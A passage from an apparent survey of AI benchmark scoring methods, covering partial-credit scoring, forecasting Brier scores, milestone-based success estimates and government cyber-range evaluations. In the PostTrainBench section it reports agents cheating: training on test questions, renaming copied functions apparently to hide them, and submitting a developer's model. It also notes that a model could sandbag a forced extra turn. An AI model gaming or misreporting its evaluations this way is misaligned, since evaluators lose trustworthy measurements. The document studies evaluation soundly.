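| SWE-fficiency (speeding up real software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

On ALE-Bench, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and pass-or-fail scoring put the whole top ten in one tier. Giving extra credit for results better than the median human's separated them into the same three tiers as the official rating. Partial credit for results below the human median made no difference, because the leading models almost always scored above it. FrontierCS mostly gives partial credit for results below those of its experts, so it will also fail to separate the top models once they regularly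 match those experts.

The evidence for giving extra credit to results that beat the reference comes mainly from ALE-Bench. With this credit, AlgoTune gained one tier, SWE-fficiency gained none, and MLE-bench lost one because of a few extreme results. Even the three tiers on ALE-Bench are uncertain, because with 40 problems only a split into two is robust. Dong and colleagues accept that the extra credit helps mainly where models already beat the reference often.

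A designer could instead raise the pass mark. Dong and colleagues tested this by splitting the ALE-Bench models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. With the pass mark at the contest winner's score, the top ten later models formed two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem. A pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models put the top ten later models in a single tier. Using six pass marks per problem worked for both groups. This has the same advantage as mixing easy and hard tasks, but requires no new tasks.

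### The clipped log-ratio

To give credit without a fixed ceiling, Dong and colleagues propose this score for each task:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

J is the measured quantity (such as speed), J_base is its value for a baseline solution, and J_ref is its value for a strong reference. G is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it isn't. The baseline scores 0, the reference scores 1, and no solution can score more than 3. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

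Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert has made it four times as fast as the original.

| Model's result | Pass or fail against the expert | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times as fast, but with wrong output | 0 | 0 |
| 10% slower than the original | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as fast | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 times as fast | 1 | 1 |
| 8 times as fast | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100 times as fast | 1 | 3 (3.32 before clipping) |

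Each doubling of speed adds half a point until the score reaches the limit. The score is logarithmic because it has to meet two requirements. It shouldn't depend on the unit, so timing a program in seconds or in minutes should give the same result. Credit should also add up, so that making a program twice as fast and then three times as fast again earns the same as making it six times as fast in one step. Logarithms are the only smooth functions that meet both requirements.

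A linear score would give the 100-fold speedup 33 points, enough to outweigh dozens of other tasks. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the total score under linear scoring but only 11% under log-ratio scoring.

The limit of 3 is a convention for handling tasks whose reference barely beats the baseline. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the program only 0.1% faster. Without the limit, that task would supply a third of the benchmark's score. Dong and colleagues recommend leaving out such tasks and replacing weak references. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) uses more demanding references from the start, comparing agents with specialised algorithms and strong competition entries on classic problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

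The same score can still represent different speedups on different tasks. To score 3, a model needs a 64-fold speedup where the expert achieved a fourfold one, but only a 1.73-fold speedup where the expert achieved 1.2-fold. An average of 1.5 therefore means that a model tends to beat the references, but it can't be converted into time saved.

The formula is more useful for comparing versions of a benchmark. Dong and colleagues found that in 57 model announcements from seven AI companies, only a third of the results on agent benchmarks could be compared with those of the same company's previous flagship. If the evaluator keeps the baseline and reference solutions fixed and records their dates, old and new results can share a scale. The evaluator has to re-run both solutions on the machine used to test the model, because running times depend on hardware.

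### Tied models on Terminal-Bench

Some pass-or-fail tests already measure a quantity but don't record it. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether it beat a threshold. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks work like this. They re-ran 13 of these tasks, changing the tests only to print the measurement. Four models attempted each task three times, and the 156 runs cost about $115.

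Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same number of passes, but their measurements differed greatly. On a financial portfolio optimisation task, all their runs passed. Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the baseline, while the other two models' median solutions were 1.3 times as fast, about the same as the reference. On a task to recover a machine-learning model, the median error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, an almost 40-fold difference.

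These differences don't produce a clear overall ranking. The measurements separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass-or-fail marking. The extra pair was Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the difference between them was no longer significant when Dong and colleagues used only the runs that passed. Three attempts per task can show that a model is much better at one task, but they can't reliably show that it is better overall.

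The method also doesn't apply to most agent tasks. In samples of 20 to 30 tasks from three other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, no task had a test that compared a quantity with a threshold. A bug fix usually works or doesn't, so a designer would have to turn it into a different task, such as making the same code faster.

### Gains from compute

The same model can score higher on an open-ended task when it gets more attempts, because each one is another chance to find a good solution. Taking the best of five attempts instead of one raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's score on FrontierCS's contest problems from 29.4 to 52.1. On the research problems, Claude Opus 4.5 led with one attempt and GPT-5.1 with five.

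Search programs that repeatedly revise and test solutions can raise scores even more. Wizwand's *Open-ended Computer Science Problem Solving on Frontier-CS* lists a score of 20.6 for GPT-5 in a single call and 61.3 for the same model inside AdaEvolve, an evolutionary search system. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the original FrontierCS test.

Extra compute doesn't always help, though. GPT-5 did worse on FrontierCS's contest problems at its high reasoning setting (12.6) than at medium (15.3). On the polyomino problem, adding one sentence of advice about how to store the grid raised its usual score from 20–70 to 80–85. A low score may therefore reflect a poor approach the model could easily have avoided.

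Evaluators could fix the budget or report cost next to the score. Dong and colleagues prefer to report cost, and they warn against combining it with the score. When they combined the two on ALE-Bench, the resulting ranking of the later models correlated negatively with their contest ratings (−0.35), because it mostly rewarded low cost. Cost still matters when quality is equal. Among six tied agents on Terminal-Bench, the median number of tokens per run varied by a factor of 7.3.

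### PostTrainBench and exploits of the scorer

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training, a central part of AI research. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 GPU, and has to train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark. The test uses four base models and seven target benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, tool use, health advice and creative writing.

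The overall score is a weighted average of the seven benchmark scores. Each weight is proportional to 1 / (official score − base score), where the official score comes from the versions that the models' developers post-trained. Closing the whole gap between the two scores therefore counts equally on every benchmark. The base models average 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%, but an agent can score higher than the official versions.

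The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, closing 36% of the gap between the base models and the official versions. Much of this gain may have come from learning to format answers properly, since showing the base models a few examples, without any training, raised their score to 18.1%. Agents did much better on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to 89% on a test of function calling, where the official version scored 67%.

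Agents also cheated. The rules forbid training on test questions or submitting a different model, and a language model checks each run. It flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents. MiniMax M2.5 trained on the GPQA test questions, repeating them ten times. Opus 4.6 was flagged 12 times in 84 runs, the most of any agent. In one case it renamed functions from the test, apparently to hide the copying. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model.

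A run flagged for cheating gets the base model's score, so an agent's total depends on how often it cheats and gets caught as well as on its skill. The checker may also miss cheating or flag honest runs. Cheating is sometimes easier to spot when the score is a quantity. In the Terminal-Bench re-run, two runs by GPT-5.3 Codex passed by cheating, and both stood out in the printed measurements.

Results on this kind of work have improved since March. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by adding structure to the agent's work. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline on five of that benchmark's six AI research tasks and roughly matched it on the sixth, post-training (0.533 against 0.539).

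Scores on the pre-training and model-serving tasks are hard to combine into one number because they use different units. In pre-training, Opus 5.5 reached a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) of 12.77, 10% lower than the baseline. In serving a model to users, it earned $11.52 per GPU-hour, 41% more than the baseline. Anyone building an overall index has to decide how large a gain on one task counts as equal to a given gain on the other.

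### Forecasting events

In a forecasting test, a model estimates the probability of events, such as a regulator approving a certain drug by the end of the year. The evaluator waits for the outcomes and computes a Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. The answer to a question can't leak before the event is decided, but it can afterwards, so each question is useful for only a limited time.

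Writing enough forecasting questions by hand takes a lot of work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025, starting from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rejected ambiguous, trivial or uncheckable questions, which left 1,499. In January 2026, agents with web access determined the outcomes.

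Five models then forecast the answers using web research that an agent had saved in October. The table splits each Brier score into two parts. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies. For a well-calibrated model, events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't.

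| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Refinement (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

About 29% of the events happened. Always forecasting 29% would have given a Brier score of 0.207, and each model's score is roughly 0.207 plus its calibration error minus its refinement. The models rank in the order their general ability would suggest, and the ranking is stable. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini 99.1% of the time.

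But a model could also move up this ranking by learning patterns in the questions the generator produces. All five models gave average forecasts of 37% to 42%, well above the share of questions that resolved to yes. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved to no. Perfect calibration would have lowered GPT-5's score to about 0.131, slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro's actual score, even if GPT-5 understood particular events no better.

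Nobody knows how far these scores could fall. If an event has a true probability of 70%, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on it. Other events are almost certain to anyone with the right information. The lowest attainable average depends on the mix of more and less predictable events, which nobody can observe because each event happens only once. Errors in the recorded outcomes also limit how low scores can go. A human expert checked 100 of the outcomes and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been discarded. With 2% of the answers wrong, someone who knew the future would still score about 0.02.

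### How chance hides small differences

Chance also makes good forecasters hard to tell apart. Suppose every event in a set has a true probability of 70%, and one model always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 60%. The first model's squared error is lower by 0.07 when an event happens and higher by 0.13 when it doesn't. On average its error is lower by 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

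It therefore takes about 340 independent questions for the expected score gap to be twice its standard error. If the second model forecast 65%, it would take about 1,340. As models approach the best attainable forecasts, their forecasts differ less, and halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed. Related questions provide less information than independent ones, and 121 of the 1,499 questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza.

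Bosse and colleagues' experiment with sub-questions shows how hard it is to interpret small gains. For each of 500 randomly chosen questions, an agent wrote three to five sub-questions whose answers would help with the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. Its Brier score was 0.132 with the sub-questions and 0.141 without them, and using them gave the better score in 94.4% of resamples. This is decent evidence of an improvement, but chance could still explain it.

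The gain also came entirely from calibration. The calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while refinement fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The sub-questions seem to have made the forecasts less overconfident or less biased, but no better at picking out which events would happen. The sub-questions also came with more research, done two days later, so splitting up the questions may not have caused the gain.

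The experiment can't show how models compare with expert forecasters, because no experts forecast the same questions. Bosse and colleagues cite studies from 2024 as evidence that models with suitable tools were already approaching or matching human forecasters, but those studies predate all five models in the table. Brier scores from different question sets aren't directly comparable, because the baseline depends on how often the events in each set happen. To compare current models with experts, an evaluator would need forecasts from both on the same questions at the same time, and enough questions to detect a small difference.

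## Success rates too low to observe: milestones and repeated attempts

On the hardest pass-or-fail tasks, a model fails every attempt, but the number of failures still puts an upper bound on its success rate. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If the true success rate were above this bound, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

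| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate (95%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that fails all four of its attempts at one of Epoch AI's open problems might still solve it half the time. Even after 30 failures in a row, its true success rate could be almost 10%. Observing a rare success takes far more attempts. At a true rate of 0.1%, 10 attempts produce at least one success about 1% of the time, 100 attempts 10% of the time, and 1,000 attempts 63% of the time.

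If a model tries 30 different tasks once each and fails them all, the 9.5% bound applies only to its average success rate across those tasks. For any one of them, a single failure is consistent with a success rate of up to 95%.

### Sampling until a success appears

The most direct way to measure a very low success rate is to repeat the task until the model passes. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2023) introduced this method as PassUntil. If the first pass comes on attempt 400, the estimated success rate is 1 in 400, or 0.25%. This estimate is very rough, since any rate from 0.006% to 0.9% would fit the result reasonably well. Continuing until the tenth pass reduces the typical error to about a third of what it is after one pass. In theory, more samples can always measure a smaller rate, which the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language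 Models* (2025) describes as infinite resolution.

Hu and colleagues wanted to study emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability as models grow. If three successive models had success rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, all three would probably score zero in ten attempts each. With tens of thousands of attempts per model, an evaluator would see the odds of success rise about tenfold from one model to the next. If that trend continued, the next three models would succeed about 9%, 50% and 91% of the time.

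Whether the trend continues depends on where the rare successes come from. Random guessing finds the right whole number between 1 and 1,000 once in a thousand tries on average, however much the models improve. Grading errors can also produce misleading successes. If the true success rate is 0.01% and the grader wrongly passes 0.1% of failures, 100,000 attempts yield about 10 real successes and 100 false ones.

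Averages over many tasks can mislead too. A 1% average success rate on 100 tasks may come from one task that the model always solves, in which case it doesn't show how close the model is to solving the other 99. A trend can also break when developers change how they build models, as they did with reasoning models.

Hu and colleagues caution that, for the tasks that showed emergence, they fitted a curve to results they already had, which is much easier than predicting new ones. They also had not extended their predictions to models with 10 billion or more parameters, and a 10-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

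*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates to larger numbers of queries for a single model, rather than from one model to the next. A developer may test a few thousand queries before release, and users may then send billions. For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model responds with some unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest one in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries. They used this pattern to forecast rare behaviours at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

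Extrapolating from tested queries to later ones looks safer to me than forecasting a future model's abilities, because the model stays the same. But it assumes that the later queries resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful if users deliberately search for the queries that produce the worst responses.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 method by Davidov and colleagues that gives a lower limit on how many responses a model will produce before its first unsafe one.

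### Multiplying the steps

Repeated sampling takes a lot of time and compute when each attempt lasts hours. A less demanding approach is to split the task into milestones, test each one separately and multiply the pass rates. A model that passes each of ten milestones 60% of the time would complete the whole task in about 0.6% of attempts (0.6^10), if the milestones are independent and one failure ends the attempt.

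Testing each of the ten steps 100 times takes 1,000 short runs and estimates the overall success rate with a standard error of about a quarter of that rate. Getting the same precision from full attempts would take about 2,500 of them. Although most would fail early, they would total about 6,100 steps.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used milestones in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested each step of a task ten times, starting the agent from a state in which a human-written solution had already completed the earlier steps. On a four-step task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 unguided runs. From these failures, they calculated a 97.5% upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the success rate for the whole task. Ten failures at the whole task would have given a bound of 31%.

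Nearly all of that precision comes from assuming that the steps are independent. Without that assumption, the evaluator knows only that an agent that completes the whole task with probability P must pass each step with probability at least P, so the chance of 40 failures is at most (1 − P)^40. The resulting upper bound on P is 8.8%, which is about 240 times as high as 1 in 2,700 and the same as 40 failures at the whole task would give.

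Steps can easily depend on each other. For example, an agent might pick a good general approach in 60% of runs and pass all ten steps, and pick a bad one in the rest and pass none. Each step, tested separately, would have a 60% pass rate, and multiplying the ten rates would give an estimate of 0.6% for the whole task, but the agent would complete it 60% of the time.

### Checking the estimates against real success rates

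*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the milestone method on ten tasks that models could complete often enough to measure directly. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and each step in a task depended on the result of the one before. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo the easier ones, with 100 full runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. Each milestone test started from a run in which the model had passed the previous milestone, rather than from a human-written solution.

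When Højmark and colleagues counted a full run as a success only if the model got every milestone right in the prescribed order, the milestone method's estimates were good, and the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on only one of ten tasks. When they counted any run with a correct final answer as a success, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

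The models reached the answer by routes that the milestones left out. If an agent has a 0.6% chance of completing a task by the planned route and a 2% chance by some other route, the milestone estimate misses more than three-quarters of its successes. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method, so the error is probably larger on work such as debugging, where there are many sensible places to start. Underestimating a model's success rate is also more dangerous than overestimating it if a developer uses the estimate to decide whether the model is safe to release.

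When an agent couldn't pass the milestones, Phuong and colleagues had an expert read several possible next actions, ordered by how likely the model was to produce them, and pick the first that seemed to make progress. Picking the i-th option multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even when the expert always picks the first option, each choice halves the estimate, so ten choices reduce it to about 0.1%, although the model might have succeeded every time without help. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low and correlated little with the true success rates.

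### What a failure costs the agent

So far, one failed step has ended the attempt. Real agents can often try again, and their chance of finishing depends on how much progress they keep after a failure. The table shows the chance of completing the earlier ten-step task, with a 60% pass rate per step, within a given total number of tries at individual steps.

| Tries at single steps | Failure sends the agent back to the start | Agent keeps its progress |
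|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 1.8% | 40% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 87% |
| 25 | 4.2% | 99% |

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this distinction to the "Implement paper" results. They calculate, at 97.5% confidence, how many tries an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is 185 if the agent starts over after every failure, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

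Whether failures erase progress matters much more when the agent gets more tries. Ten failures on each of four steps don't rule out a pass rate of 8.8% per step. With 100 tries, an agent with that pass rate would complete the task less than 0.6% of the time if failures erased its progress, and 98% of the time if they didn't.

These calculations assume that the agent has no alternative route, which Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt. They also assume that the agent does no better in practice than it did from the prepared states, which can be false if it learns from its earlier attempts.

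### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

Evaluators currently use milestones mainly in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which they test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a range called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens.

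Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the range. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish it, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs.

The completions alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. Opus 4.6's ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and if the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would have had all three completions about one time in ten. The step counts are more informative because failed runs count toward them too.

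The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs. The increase from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs. The same report says GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, while the institute's earlier figure, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), was 2 of 10, a difference that hardly matters with so few runs.

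### More tokens, more tries

No model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*. The 3/n bound therefore applies only to the budget tested. A thousand failures at 10 million tokens would put the success rate at that budget below 0.3%, but the same model might complete the range in a third of its runs at 100 million. Ten short runs also can't replace one long run with the same total number of tokens if none of the short runs is long enough to finish.

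Across software and cyber tasks, the institute found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

Keeping progress after a failure probably explains part of the benefit. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent that fails at one step can usually try again from the same point. In the ten-step example, raising the number of tries from 10 to 20 increased the completion rate from 0.6% to 87%, with no change in the agent's skill. If defenders removed an intruder after a mistake, the odds would move closer to those in the table's other column. The institute plans to add active defences to its ranges, partly because undefended ones will stop distinguishing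 between the best models.

Evaluators can also limit tokens to keep a test from saturating. On its suite of shorter cyber tasks, the institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a limit recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate their time horizons. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, since newer models make better use of extra tokens. A tight limit keeps scores comparable, but it measures what a model can do with few tokens, and anyone worried about a well-funded attacker needs the result at the higher limit.

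### When one step blocks the way

Two models can both average 16 of 32 steps but differ greatly in how often they complete the range. One might pass each step 95.3% of the time and stop at its first failure, so it completes the range in 22% of its runs. The other might always pass the first 16 steps and never pass the 17th. If a new version of the second model passes step 17 half the time and always passes the later steps, its completion rate jumps from zero to 50%. Its average step count would not have predicted this jump, since it could have stayed at 16 through several earlier versions.

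The results on "The Last Ones" suggest a similar pattern. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across ten runs, 96 of them in the three runs that finished the range. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, slightly above Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the gap between the two models' averages came from the three completed runs. This is consistent with the range having a hard stretch in the middle followed by easier steps, although averages can't show exactly where each run stopped.

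GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the step counts can't show why. The model may have lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan.

An early obstacle in a task can hide a model's ability to complete later steps. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment. Evaluators could have tested this directly by starting some runs from a prepared state just past the obstacle, as Phuong and colleagues did with every step. They could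 also publish the pass rate for each step among the runs that reach it, which would show whether progress is slowing everywhere or at one point.

### From no completions to all of them

The AI Security Institute's newest and hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

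The calculation behind the 3/n bound also works when every attempt succeeds. Twelve successes in twelve attempts put the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, so the range can't show which of the two Astra models is better, though time and cost might. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a defended company.

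Models have not yet reached the maximum score on other new ranges. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares those two models on three of these ranges, and neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

Of the three OpenAI models tested on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% and the other two scored 100%. Counting milestones might have shown how close GPT-5.6 Sol came, but milestones are harder to define when nobody has planned the route. Estimates that multiply milestone pass rates would also be least reliable here, because the other two models succeeded by finding paths the range's designers had not intended.

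## Scoring forecasts, decomposition and stopping: Meta-HCH-Bench

When nobody can set milestones for a task in advance, an evaluator can leave the planning to the model and score how well it plans. Meta-HCH-Bench, a small project from 2026, is built entirely on this idea. In *Capability-Controlled Metacognition*, Masson and Hill score a model's forecasts, its choice of sub-tasks and its decisions to stop. These process signals measure how a model works on a task, not whether it succeeds. Masson and Hill say the benchmark therefore "stays informative even when every model scores 0%" on the underlying problems. If they are right, it could distinguish between models that fail every problem, which ordinary tests can't do.

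Meta-HCH-Bench was probably an entry in a spring 2026 hackathon, announced in Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, that offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of five mental abilities. One of these was metacognition, or knowledge of one's own thinking. HCH presumably refers to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's idealised scheme in which a person answers a question by handing parts of it to copies of the same scheme.

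### A session

The benchmark has 210 generated optimisation problems in seven classes. In one class the model must find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and in another it must schedule jobs on machines. Standard optimisation software finds the best answer to each problem in under a minute, and a program checks the model's answer. Masson and Hill kept only problems on which a simple baseline method does at least 15% worse than the optimum, so every problem leaves room to improve on the baseline.

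A session lasts up to 30 minutes and its score is

max(0, 100 − gap) − 0.01 × seconds

where the gap is how much worse the answer is than the optimum, in percent. An answer with a gap of 8% after five minutes scores 92 − 3 = 89. Using the whole half hour costs 18 points.

1. In the planning turn, the model writes a plan and names its next sub-task, with a time budget and the probability that it will solve it.
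2. In each execution turn, it gives its best answer so far and the probabilities that this answer is within 2%, 5% and 10% of the optimum.
3. It also gives the probability that another turn would improve the answer, and the change in score it expects.
4. It decides whether to continue or stop.

Models write all this as ordinary text, and a second model extracts the numbers, so a formatting error doesn't ruin a run. In a separate set of tasks, the model must choose three or four problems out of six.

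| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| M1 | The forecast for a sub-task with whether the model kept the result as its best answer (Brier score) |
| M2 | The forecasts of being within 2%, 5% and 10% with the actual gap (Brier score) |
| M3 | The score when the model stopped with the score after one forced extra turn |
| M4 | The expected change in score with the actual change (average error) |
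| M5 | An area-under-the-curve score with the highest value that the model's own results allow |
| M6 | The model's choice of problems with the best choice, given its own earlier results |

### One more turn

M3 is the most original of the six. Normally nobody knows what a model would have achieved if it hadn't stopped. Masson and Hill find out by saving the state, forcing one more execution turn and checking the new answer. They then calculate

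net gain = new score − old score − 0.01 × extra seconds

and count the stop as correct if the net gain is zero or less. If the forced turn takes 60 seconds and improves nothing, the net gain is −0.6, so stopping was right. If the gap shrinks from 12% to 10% in the same minute, the net gain is +1.4, and the model should have gone on.

The comparison is fair because the same model continues from the same point. Yao and colleagues did something similar with open problems when they resumed sessions that agents had abandoned.

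However, a single forced turn is a noisy test of whether the model was right to stop. Suppose another minute has a 10% chance of gaining 20 points and otherwise gains nothing. After the 0.6-point deduction for the minute, continuing gains 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 points on average, but stopping looks correct in 90% of forced turns. Evaluators should therefore report the average net gain as well as the share of correct stops. A single turn can also be too short to show the benefit of continuing. If a model needs one turn to abandon a bad plan and a second to gain 10 points, the two one-minute turns have a net gain of 8.8 points, but the first alone has a net gain of −0.6.

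Deducting points for each second makes the score depend on the speed of the computers that run the model as well as on the model's judgement. A turn that gains one point has a net gain of −0.5 if it takes 150 seconds and +0.25 if it takes 75, so the same decision to stop can be right on slow hardware and wrong on fast hardware. Masson and Hill suggest deducting points for tokens instead where developers disclose how many a model used.

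Training a model on this measure would create a worse problem, because the model could get its stops counted as correct by making no effort in the forced turn. This would not lower its final score, since the forced turn comes after the session has ended.

### Murphy's decomposition

To see what the forecasts can measure, it helps to split the Brier score into parts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy did this in 1973, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Suppose a model makes N forecasts. It gives the probability P_k in n_k of them, and a share f_k of those come true. Over all the forecasts, a share f comes true. Then

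Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (n_k/N) × (f_k − P_k)²
- Resolution = Σ (n_k/N) × (f_k − f)²
- Uncertainty = f × (1 − f)

Reliability is the calibration error from Bosse and colleagues' forecasting study, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the refinement from the same study. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the overall success rate.

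For example, a model might give itself an 80% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and solve 30 of them, then give itself a 20% chance on each of another 50 and solve 10. The overall success rate is 40%, so uncertainty is 0.24. Reliability is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.02, because only the first group was miscalibrated, and resolution is 0.04. The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

The Brier skill score compares this result with the score for always forecasting the success rate:

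skill = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

In the example it is 0.08. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and a negative value means the model would have done better by quoting the average every time. Such a constant forecast is perfectly reliable but has no resolution, since it doesn't distinguish one task from another. The formulas come from weather forecasting but apply equally well to a model's forecasts about itself. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) calls it "obviously irrelevant" whether humans or machines produce the probabilities.

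### Results from six models

Masson and Hill tested two models from each of three developers.

| Model | Skill on sub-tasks (M1) | Skill on answer quality (M2) | Resolution (M2) | Error in expected change, points (M4) | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | +0.19 | +0.53 | 0.12 | 1.85 | 33% |
| Claude Opus | −0.01 | +0.18 | 0.07 | 1.82 | 82% |
| Gemini Flash | −0.79 | −0.44 | 0.03 | 5.94 | 49% |
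| Gemini 3 Pro | – | +0.50 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.35 | −2.14 | 0.00 | 2.08 | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.14 | −3.17 | 0.01 | 7.99 | 86% |

The forecasts contain information that the success rates don't. Sonnet gave a valid answer only a third of the time but had the best skill at judging its answers, while GPT-5.4 usually gave valid answers but was terrible at judging them. GPT-5.4's resolution of 0.01 means its forecasts barely separated its good answers from its bad ones. With so little resolution, its skill score of −3.17 is possible only if the outcomes it was forecasting mostly went the same way. Even a model that was always completely certain of meeting the mark would have to miss it about 76% of the time to score that badly.

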